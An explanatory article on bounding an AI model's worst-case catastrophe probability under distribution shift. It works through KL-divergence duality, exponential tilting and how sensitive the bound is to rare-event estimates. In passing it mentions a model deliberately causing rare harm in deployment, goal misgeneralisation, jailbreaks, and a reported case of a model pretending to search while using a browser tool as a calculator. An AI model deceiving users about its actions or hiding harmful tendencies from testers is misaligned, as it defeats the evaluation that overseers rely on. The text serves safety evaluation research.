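# Worst-case catastrophe probability in dual form, and its dependence on rare-event estimates

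## The question: how likely is a catastrophe if the distribution shifts?

The worst-case catastrophe probability of an AI model is the highest chance of a catastrophic failure under any pattern of use within a stated distance of the pattern its developer tested. Two older fields supply the tools for calculating it. Distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of operations research, deals with the worst case over a set of probability distributions. Rare-event analysis, which scientists apply to phase transitions and aircraft accidents, among other things, deals with probabilities too small to measure by waiting for the event to happen.

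Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on prompts like last month's and finds that it fails catastrophically on one in a million. Next month's prompts will differ. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post about replaying old conversations through an unreleased model, lists product changes, new tools, world events and the season among the causes. The release can also change the prompts, since people may ask different things of a more capable model. The one-in-a-million rate applies to the old mix of prompts, and the developer wants to know how high it could rise under a new mix that nobody has seen yet.

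### The event and its probability

The tested mix is the base distribution, P. It must be specified fully enough that someone can draw samples from it. The catastrophe event, A, is the set of outcomes that a fixed yes-or-no test marks as catastrophic. The base probability, p, is the probability of A under P. For this developer, p is 10⁻⁶.

Deciding what belongs in A is itself hard. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines a catastrophic behaviour as one that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. Under this definition, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic. The Center's default plan for the test is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine what the stronger one proposes to do, but it says it does not yet know how to build a detector with the properties it wants. The mathematics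 requires only that the test be fixed in advance. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) show how to turn an informal worry about buggy code into a formal event. GPT-4 is given the model's code and asked whether it contains bugs, and the event occurs if the answer ends in "yes". Any mistakes GPT-4 makes in grading therefore affect p.

The base probability also depends on both the model and the distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) build artificial prompt distributions from the vocabulary of a second language model, and the measured risk of the same target varies considerably with their choice of second model. They caution against treating these controlled reference measures as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

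### Distance between distributions

To say that next month's distribution, Q, is "close" to P, one needs a measure of distance. The usual choice here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(Q||P) = the sum over outcomes x of Q(x) × log( Q(x) / P(x) )

This divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability under Q to its probability under P. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite if Q puts any probability where P puts none.

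Suppose there are only two outcomes, "fails" and "doesn't fail", and P gives failure a probability of 10⁻⁶. If Q raises that to one in a thousand, the failure term contributes 0.001 × log(1000), about 0.0069 nats. The other term is slightly negative, about −0.0010, because Q makes safe outcomes slightly less likely. The total is 0.0059 nats. Other values of Q follow in the same way:

| Probability of failure under Q | KL(Q\|\|P) in nats, when p = 10⁻⁶ |
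|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.000014 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0059 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.082 |
| 1 in 2 | 6.2 |
| certain | 13.8 |

A thousandfold rise in the failure rate produces very little divergence. KL(Q||P) averages the log ratio of the probabilities over Q, and failures are still rare under Q, so the large ratio for failures gets little weight. The order of the arguments also matters. For the one-in-a-thousand case, KL(P||Q) is 0.00099 nats, about a sixth of the KL(Q||P) value in the table.

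The divergence ball of radius ρ contains every distribution Q with KL(Q||P) at most ρ. The worst-case probability, q*, is the largest probability that any distribution in the ball assigns to A. In the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) call such a set an ambiguity set and the maximisation over it "nature's subproblem", as though nature chose the worst distribution after the decision-maker had committed. Distributionally robust optimization then looks for the decision with the best worst-case outcome. In the developer's problem the model is already fixed, so only nature's subproblem remains.

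With two outcomes, the table gives q* directly. For example, a ball of radius 0.0059 has a worst-case catastrophe probability of one in a thousand. For real prompts, which are far more numerous, convex duality replaces a seemingly hopeless search through every distribution with the dual problem. The dual is a minimisation over one or two numbers and uses only averages under P.

### Which randomness shifts

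Users send unpredictable prompts, and the language model samples its reply, so the same prompt can get different answers. In published work, P describes the randomness in the prompts, in the sampling, or in both.

Wu and Hilton treat only the prompt as random. Their models always output the highest-scoring token (a word or piece of a word), so the prompt determines the output and A can be treated as a set of prompts. Eshra and colleagues do the same. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, hold the prompt fixed and ask how often the sampled completion is extreme. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, also fix the query and ask how often the sampled answer is harmful. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*,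 tested a method at OpenAI in which both the prompt and the completion are random. They draw a conversation from past traffic, cut it off after a user's message and let the candidate model sample the next reply.

The difference matters little for estimating p. Hilton (2025) remarked in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Alignment Research Center's work, that the model's random bits can be treated as an extra part of the input, which gives an equivalent problem. But the difference is large for the worst case. Two models could each have p = 10⁻⁶ when both prompts and outputs are random, where the first always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, and the second has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful completion on every prompt. A change of users could raise the first model's failure rate to 100% but couldn't affect the second's. The second's could change only if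 the outputs were generated differently, such as with a higher sampling temperature or by a fine-tuned copy of the model.

KL divergence also splits into a prompt part and an output part. The divergence between two joint distributions over prompts and outputs equals the divergence between their prompt distributions plus the divergence between their output distributions for each prompt, averaged over the new prompts. If a developer ships exactly the model it tested, with the same settings, the output part is zero. But a ball around the joint distribution also includes distributions where the prompts stay the same and only the outputs change, by up to the full radius. Its worst case is therefore at least as high as the worst case over prompts alone, and for the second model it is higher than users could cause by changing their prompts.

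A result about one prompt's completions also doesn't carry over to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary, non-adversarial rewrites of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, and they call a single query's estimate a poor proxy for behaviour in deployment.

### Why anyone wants a probability too small to sample

Wu and Hilton, both at the Alignment Research Center, give two main reasons to care about the probability of a behaviour so rare that it never appears in training.

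The first is scale. A system may run on many more inputs in deployment than in training, and for some behaviours even one occurrence is too many. Angell and colleagues calculate that if one query in a million produces a harmful output, a million queries a day would produce one harmful output a day on average. (The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%.) They also note that people now query language models billions of times a day, which at the same rate would mean thousands of harmful outputs daily. The Alignment Research Center adds that a model could have a constant chance of deliberately causing harm, low enough that it doesn't do so in training but high enough that it eventually does in deployment.

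Distribution shift is the other reason, and Hilton called it the main one in his talk. Inputs that were extremely rare in training can become common later. An attacker may search for them, as people do when they write "jailbreaks", prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training. Even without an attacker, a model may pursue the wrong goal in new situations if the goal it learned matched the intended one only in training.

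These reasons call for different quantities. Under the scale argument, the distribution stays fixed and the expected number of failures is p times the number of prompts, so an estimate of p that is ten times too low makes the expected failure count ten times too low. Under the shift argument, the developer cares about the probability under Q, and p matters only through what it implies about Q. An audience member at Hilton's talk asked why, if shift is the worry, the probability of catastrophe on a plain distribution should represent the probability on an adversarial one. Hilton answered that adversarial training faces the same difficulty, since it also depends on somebody coming up with plausible situations, but he said he doubted this was a very good answer. The Center acknowledges in its own essay that an estimate on a fixed distribution might provide very little information about what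 happens in practice. A bound over a divergence ball gives a more definite answer, at least for the distributions inside the ball.

Either way, somebody has to supply p, and plain sampling soon becomes inadequate as failures get rarer. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, a large sample for safety testing. Even so, OpenAI does not expect the method, as run in those experiments, to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and the developer's failure is five times rarer than that. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a run of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no failures and so giving a zero estimate.

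Importance sampling is the standard way round this. It draws from a different distribution, the proposal R, under which the event is more common, and weights each draw x by P(x)/R(x). The expected value of weight × (1 if x is in A, otherwise 0) under R equals p, because the R(x) in the chance of drawing x cancels the R(x) in the weight. Suppose prompts are six-digit strings, all one million equally likely under P, and the model fails only on 777777. An evaluator who suspects that sevens cause trouble picks each digit from a proposal that gives 7 half the time and the other nine digits equally often otherwise. The failing string now comes up on average once in 64 draws, and each hit counts as 10⁻⁶ × 64 = 0.000064 instead of 1. In 640 draws the evaluator can expect about ten hits, give or take three, and ten hits give an estimate of 10 × 0.000064 / 640 = 10⁻⁶, which is the true probability.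 Plain sampling with the same 640 draws would return zero more than 99.9% of the time. The proposal must give positive probability to every part of A that has positive probability under P. If the evaluator's proposal never produced 7s, the estimate would be zero and nothing in the sample would show that it was wrong.

The weights also require the ratio P(x)/R(x), which is much easier to compute for outputs than for prompts, because a language model assigns a probability to every completion it samples, but nobody has a formula for the probability that a ChatGPT user types a particular sentence. Wu and Hilton avoid this problem by constructing their own prompt distributions, drawing each token independently from a known list. For real traffic, Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions of their method could oversample the conversations more likely to go wrong and then correct for the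 oversampling.

### Two hopes for a robust bound

Importance sampling takes work, and a good proposal can be hard to find, so it would help if the worst-case bound needed only a crude estimate of p. The two-outcome example suggests that it might, provided the estimate isn't zero. Wu and Hilton observe that a sample mean cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. In a ball of radius 0.0059, the first gives a worst case of about 4 in 10,000 and the second a little under 2 in 10,000, so a difference of ten orders of magnitude in p changes q* by a factor of less than three. But if the estimate is zero, every Q that gives A any probability is infinitely far away, so the calculation gives the most reassuring answer possible, a worst case of zero at every radius, without any evidence to support it.

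The other hope is that a ball of usable size covers the shifts that really happen. Williams and colleagues have some encouraging data on shifts in prompts. In their forecasts for GPT-5.4, the change in prompts since the previous model accounted for fairly little of the error. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Their biggest miss was a 21-fold underestimate of how often the model would use a browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search. That error seems to have come mostly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and so from the output side. However, the data cover only behaviours common enough to count, across successive releases of one product, and they caution against treating the results as evidence of robustness to abrupt changes in a model's abilities. If a model fails only on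 a trigger missing from P, the ball would not cover that failure at all.

KL(Q||P) also counts every difference between two months of prompts, including changes of topic and phrasing that have nothing to do with catastrophe. The table shows that a radius of 13.8 nats is enough to include a distribution on which the model always fails. q* is therefore informative only if the radius needed to include next month's traffic is far smaller, and the developer can't determine that from p alone.

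## Turning the worst case into an expectation under the base distribution

Suppose the developer has settled on a radius ρ and wants the worst case inside the ball. It is easiest to solve a slightly more general problem than the yes-or-no one. Let L(x) be a graded loss, a number that scores how bad outcome x is: say 0 for a harmless reply, 0.5 for a reply that helps someone do moderate damage, and 1 for a catastrophe. (A yes-or-no test is the case where L is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, so that the average loss is just the probability of A.) Write E_Q[L] for the average loss when outcomes come from Q. The problem is then:

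maximise E_Q[L] over all distributions Q with KL(Q||P) ≤ ρ

For KL divergence, duality reduces this to a search over a single number.

### Putting a price on divergence

The standard move in constrained optimisation is to replace a hard limit with a price. Instead of forbidding a divergence above ρ, charge λ units of loss for every nat above ρ, and refund λ for every nat below it. The resulting expression is the Lagrangian:

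E_Q[L] − λ × ( KL(Q||P) − ρ )

For any Q inside the ball, the bracket is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is at least E_Q[L]. If the developer maximises the Lagrangian over all distributions, including those outside the ball, the maximum is at least the worst case inside the ball. Each positive λ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case, and the developer wants the λ that gives the lowest bound.

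Hu and Hong, in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that the lowest upper bound equals the worst case, under a condition on the tail of the loss that comes up below. They describe Q by its likelihood ratio r(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times more probable x is under Q than under P. Then E_Q[L] equals E_P[r × L] and KL(Q||P) equals E_P[r × log r], so every average under the unknown Q becomes an average under the known P. The first expression is linear in r and the second is convex, which makes the problem convex. In convex problems, we normally expect no gap between the lowest upper bound and the worst case.

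Now write θ for 1/λ and collect the terms that involve Q:

ρ/θ + (1/θ) × ( θ × E_Q[L] − KL(Q||P) )

The radius appears only in the first term, which doesn't depend on Q. We therefore choose Q to maximise the bracket, which is a reward for high loss minus a penalty for differing from P.

### The Gibbs variational formula

That maximum has a closed form. Let Z(θ) = E_P[exp(θL)], the average under the base distribution of the exponentiated loss. Then

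log Z(θ) = the maximum over all Q of θ × E_Q[L] − KL(Q||P)

The proof needs only one new object, the tilted distribution:

Q_θ(x) = P(x) × exp(θL(x)) / Z(θ)

This is P with every outcome reweighted by the exponential of θ times its loss, and then divided by Z(θ) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives log( Q_θ(x)/P(x) ) = θL(x) − log Z(θ). Average both sides over outcomes drawn from any Q. The right side becomes θ × E_Q[L] − log Z(θ). The left side becomes KL(Q||P) − KL(Q||Q_θ), because the two divergences share a log Q(x) term that cancels. Rearranging gives:

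θ × E_Q[L] − KL(Q||P) = log Z(θ) − KL(Q||Q_θ)

The left side equals log Z(θ) minus the KL divergence of Q from the tilted distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the left side is at most log Z(θ) and reaches that value only when Q is the tilted distribution.

This result is called the Gibbs variational formula or the Donsker–Varadhan variational principle. *Information from coincidences* (2026) treats the two as the same, and *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) credits the result to a 1975 paper by Donsker and Varadhan. It is closely tied to large deviations, the theory of how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. In *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013) remark that a large-deviations analysis of any system can start from it. They also describe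 the use relevant here, which is to compute an exponential average under a "nominal" model and get a bound for every model within a given divergence of it.

### The dual

Substituting log Z(θ) for the bracket, and then choosing the best θ, gives the dual:

worst case of E_Q[L] = the minimum over θ > 0 of ( ρ + log Z(θ) ) / θ

The upper-bound half of this takes two lines to check, and Papamichalis, Ruane and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models*, use the same argument to see how far conclusions about social and brain networks depend on the statistical model. For any Q in the ball, the Gibbs formula gives θ × E_Q[L] ≤ KL(Q||P) + log Z(θ), which is at most ρ + log Z(θ). Divide by θ. The inequality holds for every positive θ, so a developer who picks a poor θ gets a bound that is too cautious but still true, provided the value of Z(θ) is right. (How to estimate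 Z from samples is a separate and harder matter.)

For the other half, some distribution in the ball has to reach the bound. The derivative of log Z(θ) is Z′(θ)/Z(θ), which works out as E_P[L × exp(θL)] / Z(θ). This is the average loss under the tilted distribution; call it m(θ). Averaging log(Q_θ/P) under Q_θ itself then gives the tilted distribution's own divergence from the base:

KL(Q_θ||P) = θ × m(θ) − log Z(θ)

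Differentiating the dual expression ( ρ + log Z(θ) ) / θ produces the same quantity again:

slope of the dual expression = ( KL(Q_θ||P) − ρ ) / θ²

So as θ grows, the dual expression falls while the tilted distribution is inside the ball, is flat when the tilted distribution is on the boundary, and rises once the tilted distribution is outside. The tilted distribution crosses the boundary only once, because its divergence from P increases with θ. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), which applies exponential tilting to reinforcement learning, gives the derivative of this divergence as θ times the variance of the loss under the tilted distribution, which is positive unless the loss is constant.

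The condition KL(Q_θ||P) = ρ therefore determines θ. At that θ, ρ + log Z(θ) equals θ × m(θ), so the dual value is m(θ), the average loss under the tilted distribution Q_θ. Because Q_θ is in the ball, the bound is exact and Q_θ is the worst case. θ can be found numerically by bisection, raising it when the divergence is below ρ and lowering it when the divergence is above ρ.

Hu and Hong credit this maximiser to earlier work by Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, economists who adapted robust control to models they didn't fully trust, and by Henry Lam, who studied simulations with misspecified inputs. By Hu and Hong's account, all three had guessed the form of the solution and then verified it. Hu and Hong instead derived it systematically for distributions of any kind, discrete or continuous, bounded or not, and found that the robust problem is often about as hard as the original one.

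### A worked example

Take losses of 0, 0.5 and 1 with base probabilities 0.989, 0.01 and 0.001, and a radius of 0.05 nats. The average loss under P is 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.006. The normaliser is

Z(θ) = 0.989 + 0.01 × exp(θ/2) + 0.001 × exp(θ)

Here is what happens at several tilt strengths:

| θ | Z(θ) | Average loss under tilted distribution | KL(Q_θ\|\|P) | Dual expression, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
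| 1 | 1.0082 | 0.0109 | 0.0027 | 0.0582 |
| 2 | 1.0236 | 0.0205 | 0.0177 | 0.0366 |
| 2.75 | 1.0442 | 0.0339 | 0.0500 | 0.0339 |
| 3 | 1.0539 | 0.0403 | 0.0685 | 0.0342 |
| 4 | 1.1175 | 0.0819 | 0.2166 | 0.0403 |

At θ = 2 the tilted distribution lies inside the ball, so the worst case is at least 0.0205, and the dual expression gives an upper bound of 0.0366. The two bounds meet at θ of about 2.75, where the divergence reaches 0.05. The worst-case average loss is about 0.034, more than five times the base value. A developer who stopped at θ = 3 would report 0.0342, which is slightly too high but safe to use as an upper bound.

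The worst-case distribution gives the three outcomes probabilities of about 0.947, 0.038 and 0.015. Compared with the base distribution, the middle outcome is almost four times as likely, the worst outcome is fifteen times as likely, and the harmless outcome is only about 4% less likely.

Z at this tilt is 1.0442, and log Z is positive only because Z exceeds 1. The harmless outcome contributes 0.989 to Z at every θ, so it adds nothing to the excess. The excess comes entirely from the two rare outcomes, which together make up 1.1% of the base distribution. The middle one adds 0.01 × (3.96 − 1) = 0.0296, and the worst, with a probability of one in a thousand, adds 0.001 × (15.64 − 1) = 0.0146, a third of the total. If a sample contained neither outcome, the estimate of Z would be 1 for every θ. The dual expression would then be 0.05/θ, which approaches zero as θ grows, giving the same false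 worst case of zero as a zero estimate of p.

The 0.0339 is also the sum of two terms, ρ/θ = 0.0182 and log Z(θ)/θ = 0.0157. Economists call the second term entropic risk, and some robust methods use it directly. They fix θ in advance, let Q be any distribution, and penalise divergence instead of capping it. Melo (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*, a study of how people decide what information to pay attention to, warns against confusing the penalty with the cap. Someone who fixes θ at 2.75 and reports 0.0157 has not bounded the average loss over the ball of radius 0.05. The two approaches correspond only when λ is the multiplier for that radius, and even then ρ/θ must be added to the entropic risk to get the bound.

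### Small radii, and another reading of the radius

When ρ is very small, so is the best θ, and only the mean and variance of the loss matter. If μ is the average loss under P and V is its variance, log Z(θ) is roughly θμ + θ²V/2. The dual expression becomes μ + ρ/θ + θV/2, which is smallest at θ = √(2ρ/V) and gives:

worst case ≈ μ + √(2ρV)

Papamichalis and colleagues derive an expansion of this kind, in which the worst-case loss rises like the square root of the radius ρ and approaches the ordinary average as ρ goes to zero. Because of the square root, a small increase in divergence raises the worst-case loss most when ρ is near zero. Hu and Hong show that the approximation is exact at every radius if the loss follows a normal distribution.

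Catastrophic losses are far from normally distributed, however. In the three-outcome example, V is 0.00346 and the square-root formula gives 0.006 + 0.0186 = 0.0246, about a quarter below the true worst case of 0.0339. The variance doesn't capture how sharply exp(θL) rises for the rarest outcome. A developer who used the formula as a shortcut would therefore get an underestimate that could be mistaken for an upper bound.

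Hu and Hong also found a result that helps interpret the radius. If ρ = log(1/β), the dual value is an upper bound on the loss that P exceeds with probability β. This follows from the exponential form of Markov's inequality: the probability under P that L is at least t is at most Z(θ) × exp(−θt), and substituting the dual expression for t makes this bound exp(−ρ), which is β. So a radius of about 3.0 nats corresponds to β = 0.05, and the worst-case average over a 3-nat ball is at least as high as the 95th percentile of the loss under P. A radius of 0.5 corresponds to β ≈ 0.61. The example's radius of 0.05 corresponds to β ≈ 0.95, where the tail bound is nearly vacuous although the worst-case bound is still informative.

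### When the formula breaks or saturates

The derivation needs Z(θ) to be finite for at least one positive θ. Any bounded loss meets this condition, including every loss scored from 0 to 1, but a loss measured in dollars or deaths might not. For example, if the chance of a loss above m is 1/m² for every m ≥ 1, the average loss is 2. Raising the chance of a loss above one million from 10⁻¹² to 0.1%, and scaling down the other probabilities in proportion, increases the average to about 2,000 with a divergence of only 0.02 nats. The same change for losses above one billion gives an average of about two million and a divergence of 0.034 nats. Raising the threshold further, while shifting slightly less probability each time, can make the average arbitrarily large within a 0.05-nat ball.

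Hu and Hong prove that, in general, if Z(θ) is infinite for every positive θ, the worst case is infinite at every positive radius. They add that the same problem affects any distance that KL divergence bounds from above in a suitable sense, such as total variation or Hellinger distance, so replacing KL with one of these doesn't help. Capping the loss avoids the problem, and a yes-or-no test is an extreme form of capping.

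When the loss is unbounded, Z(θ) can be finite up to some θ and infinite beyond it. The minimum may then fall at that value of θ, with the tilted distribution still strictly inside the ball. The dual value remains correct, but no single distribution attains it.

For bounded losses, the exception occurs at large radii. Let κ be the probability under P of the highest possible loss. Conditioning P on the outcomes with that loss gives a distribution whose divergence from P is log(1/κ). If ρ is at least that large, the ball contains this distribution, and no distribution has a higher expected loss. The dual expression then keeps falling as θ grows and approaches the highest loss without reaching it at any finite θ, which corresponds to λ = 0. In the example κ is 0.001, so for any radius of 6.91 nats or more the worst-case loss is 1 and the developer learns nothing from it. If the loss is continuous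 and P assigns zero probability to its maximum, the worst case approaches that maximum as ρ grows but never reaches it.

Atar and colleagues object that the Gibbs formula, though good for ordinary probabilities, is "not useful" for rare ones, because relative error is usually what matters for rare events. They replace it with bounds based on Rényi divergence, a generalisation of KL. Their objection is fair if the goal is to show that a rare event stays rare. But the dual is exact for the KL ball. If the answer is far above the base rate, that is because the ball contains distributions under which the event is much more common, and a developer who finds those distributions implausible needs a different ball.

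### Other divergences

KL divergence belongs to a family. Take any convex function f with f(1) = 0 and define the divergence of Q from P as E_P[f(r)], where r is again the likelihood ratio Q/P. The choice f(t) = t log t − t + 1 gives KL. The dual for the whole family uses the convex conjugate of f:

f\*(s) = the maximum over t ≥ 0 of s × t − f(t)

One can think of s as the payment for each unit of likelihood ratio and f(t) as the cost of a ratio of t. The conjugate is then the best available profit. The general dual is:

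worst case = the minimum over λ ≥ 0 and η of η + λρ + λ × E_P[ f\*( (L − η)/λ ) ]

There are two numbers to find because there are two constraints, each with its own multiplier. As before, λ is the multiplier for the limit on divergence. The new one, η, is the multiplier for the requirement that the ratios average to 1 under P, which Q must meet to be a probability distribution. Once both multipliers are fixed, the choice of ratio for one outcome no longer affects the choice for any other, so the maximisation splits into a separate problem for each outcome, and f\* gives the maximum value of each.

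Kuhn and colleagues credit Aharon Ben-Tal and co-authors with a version of this result for discrete base distributions in 2013, and Alexander Shapiro with extending it to general ones in 2017. Their own proof requires a positive radius, an f that is continuous at 1, and an average loss under P that isn't minus infinity.

For KL, Melo shows how to eliminate the second number, η. The conjugate is f\*(s) = exp(s) − 1, so the expression to minimise is η + λρ − λ + λ × exp(−η/λ) × E_P[exp(L/λ)]. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives η = λ × log E_P[exp(L/λ)]. Substituting this back gives λρ + λ × log E_P[exp(L/λ)], which is the earlier dual with θ = 1/λ.

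The worst-case likelihood ratio for each outcome is the derivative of f\* at s = (L − η)/λ, wherever that derivative exists. So the choice of divergence decides how strongly the worst case favours bad outcomes:

| Divergence | f(t) | Worst-case ratio as a function of s |
|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t − t + 1 | exp(s) |
| Pearson χ² | (t − 1)² | 1 + s/2, or 0 if that is negative |
| Likelihood | −log t + t − 1 | 1/(1 − s) |
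| Ratio capped at 1/β | 0 up to t = 1/β, infinite above | 0 or 1/β |

In the three-outcome example, the KL ratios are 0.96, 3.79 and 14.98, each about four times the one before. Under Pearson χ² they would increase by equal steps, unless the cut-off at zero applied. Under a cap on the ratio, each outcome would get either the maximum ratio or zero, apart from ties at the threshold. Only KL yields exponential weights. The derivatives of f and f\* are inverse functions, so if the weights are exponential in s, the derivative of f must be a logarithm. Then f is a multiple of t log t plus a linear term, and the divergence is KL up to a constant factor.

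An exponential is never zero, so the KL worst case keeps every outcome that P can produce as long as θ is finite. Under Pearson χ² or a cap, the worst case may drop the mildest outcomes.

Divergences in the family also differ in how they treat outcomes that P can't produce. If f(t) grows faster than any straight line, as it does for KL and Pearson χ², giving such an outcome any probability makes the divergence infinite. For the likelihood divergence and total variation, it stays finite, so the ball contains distributions that put weight on failures absent from P. Kuhn and colleagues show that the dual then also requires η plus λ times the limiting slope of f to be at least the highest loss over all possible outcomes. To apply this constraint, the developer has to know the highest possible loss, including losses from outcomes that P never produces.

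## The yes-or-no case: a bound that depends only on the base probability

With a yes-or-no test, exp(θL) takes only two values: exp(θ), which has probability p under P, and 1, which has probability 1 − p. The normaliser is therefore

Z(θ) = 1 − p + p × exp(θ)

and the dual becomes

q* = the minimum over θ > 0 of ( ρ + log(1 − p + p × exp(θ)) ) / θ

The bound depends only on p and the radius. Two chatbots with the same base probability get the same bound, even if one fails on a single strange prompt and the other on a million ordinary ones. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, credit this observation to earlier work on chance constraints, which are limits on the probability that a design fails. They use it to work out how many examples a classifier needs if its test data may shift.

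### One equation for the worst case

The tilted distribution gives A a probability of q = p × exp(θ) / Z(θ). Solving for θ gives

θ = log( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) )

so the tilt strength is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of a catastrophe rise. The worst case is the tilted distribution whose divergence from P is exactly ρ. That divergence is θq − log Z(θ), and since Z(θ) = (1 − p)/(1 − q), it simplifies to

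kl(q||p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

This is the earlier two-outcome calculation written for any p and q. The worst-case probability q* is the q above p at which kl(q||p) = ρ. Because kl(q||p) increases as q rises above p, there is only one such q, and bisection finds it quickly. For p = 10⁻⁶ and ρ = 0.1, q* is 0.0119. The dual gives the same value, since the best θ is 9.40, log Z(θ) is 0.0120 there, and (0.1 + 0.0120)/9.40 is 0.0119.

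Aigner-Horev and colleagues also give a short proof that needs no duality. For any Q in the ball, the likelihood ratio Q/P can be replaced on A by its average over A, and off A by its average there. This leaves Q(A) and the total probability unchanged, and by Jensen's inequality it doesn't increase the divergence. The ball therefore also contains a distribution with the same Q(A) whose likelihood ratio is q/p throughout A and (1 − q)/(1 − p) everywhere else, so it is enough to search over q instead of over all distributions. The same argument works for other convex divergences, with a different two-outcome formula in place of kl.

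For KL there is also an exact account of where the divergence goes:

KL(Q||P) = kl(q||p) + q × KL(Q given A || P given A) + (1 − q) × KL(Q given not-A || P given not-A)

The kl term is the part of the divergence that comes from making catastrophes more common. The other two terms come from changing the relative probabilities of outcomes within the catastrophes and within the safe outcomes. These changes don't affect Q(A), so both terms are zero in the worst case.

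### What the worst case looks like

The worst-case distribution is a mixture. With probability q* it draws from P conditioned on A, and with probability 1 − q* it draws from P conditioned on not-A. (Drawing from the first of these requires a supply of catastrophes, which is exactly what a developer with a rare failure lacks.)

For p = 10⁻⁶ and ρ = 0.1, every failing outcome becomes about 12,000 times as likely, and every safe outcome becomes 1.2% less likely. The proportions within each group stay the same, so if 3% of the safe prompts were in French before, 3% still are. Real traffic also changes in topic and phrasing, which uses up some of the radius, so its failure rate has to stay below q*.

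Making catastrophe certain requires a divergence from P of at least log(1/p) nats, which equals the divergence from P of P conditioned on A. *Lower tails via relative entropy* (2021) proves this equality for any event of positive probability. As with graded losses, the bound saturates at q* = 1 once ρ reaches log(1/p). This threshold is 13.8 nats for p = 10⁻⁶, 20.7 for 10⁻⁹ and 27.6 for 10⁻¹².

Past the threshold, the developer only needs to know that p is at least exp(−ρ), not its exact value. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proves a parallel result for an agent that learns in a simulator and must then handle any environment in a KL ball around it. Once the radius reaches log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability in the simulator, the agent must plan for the worst path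 the simulator could produce. For each state and action, the number of samples it needs then grows like 1/p_min, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of how accurate the answer has to be. This makes sense if the agent only has to learn which outcomes are possible.

Below the threshold, a partial catastrophe costs no more than its share of the full price. Mix P conditioned on A, with weight w, and P itself, with weight 1 − w. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's divergence from P is at most w × log(1/p). Setting w = ρ/log(1/p) keeps it inside the ball, so

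q* ≥ ρ / log(1/p)

whenever the right-hand side is at most 1. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that q* approaches this ratio as p goes to zero with ρ fixed. The approach is slow, though, and it comes from above, so the ratio is an underestimate of the worst case and the developer shouldn't report it as an upper bound.

### How much an error in p matters

The table shows the worst case at a radius of 0.1 nats.

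| Base probability p | Worst case q* | q*/p | ρ/log(1/p) | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.037 | 37 | 0.014 | 0.27 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.012 | 12,000 | 0.0072 | 0.11 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0068 | 6.8 million | 0.0048 | 0.064 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0047 | 4.7 billion | 0.0036 | 0.045 |

When p falls by a factor of a million, from one in a million to one in a trillion, q* falls by a factor of 2.5.

The last column is the percentage change in q* for each one percent change in p. To derive it, hold kl(q||p) fixed at ρ and let p move slightly. The derivative of kl with respect to q is log( q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q)) ), which is θ again. The derivative with respect to p is −(q − p)/(p(1 − p)). For the two effects to cancel, q must change at the rate (q − p)/(p(1 − p)θ) per unit of p. Multiplying by p/q turns this into percentages:

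elasticity = (q* − p) / ( q* × (1 − p) × θ )

When q* is far above p but still small, this is roughly 1/log(q*/p). For p = 10⁻⁶ it is 1/9.4, or about 0.11, so a developer whose estimate of p is 1% too low gets a bound about a tenth of a percent too low. Large errors in p also change the bound relatively little. If the true p is 10⁻⁶, the correct bound is 0.0119. A developer who believes p is 10⁻⁷ gets 0.0096, and one who believes it is 10⁻⁵ gets 0.0157.

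This insensitivity depends on the radius being large compared with p. For a very small radius, the square-root approximation for graded losses applies, with an average loss of p and a variance of p(1 − p). It gives

q* ≈ p + √(2ρp)

when p is small. With p = 10⁻⁶ and ρ = 10⁻⁸, the formula gives 1.141 × 10⁻⁶ and the exact answer is 1.145 × 10⁻⁶. The elasticity is 0.94, so nearly all of any error in p passes straight through to the bound. A developer who believes p is 10⁻⁷ would report 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, almost eight times too low.

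The regimes join smoothly. As long as q* is small, the ratio u = q*/p satisfies

u × log u − u + 1 = ρ/p

so the ratio ρ/p decides how much the ball amplifies the event. When ρ equals p, u is e, about 2.7, and the elasticity is 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. Here is the whole range for p = 10⁻⁶:

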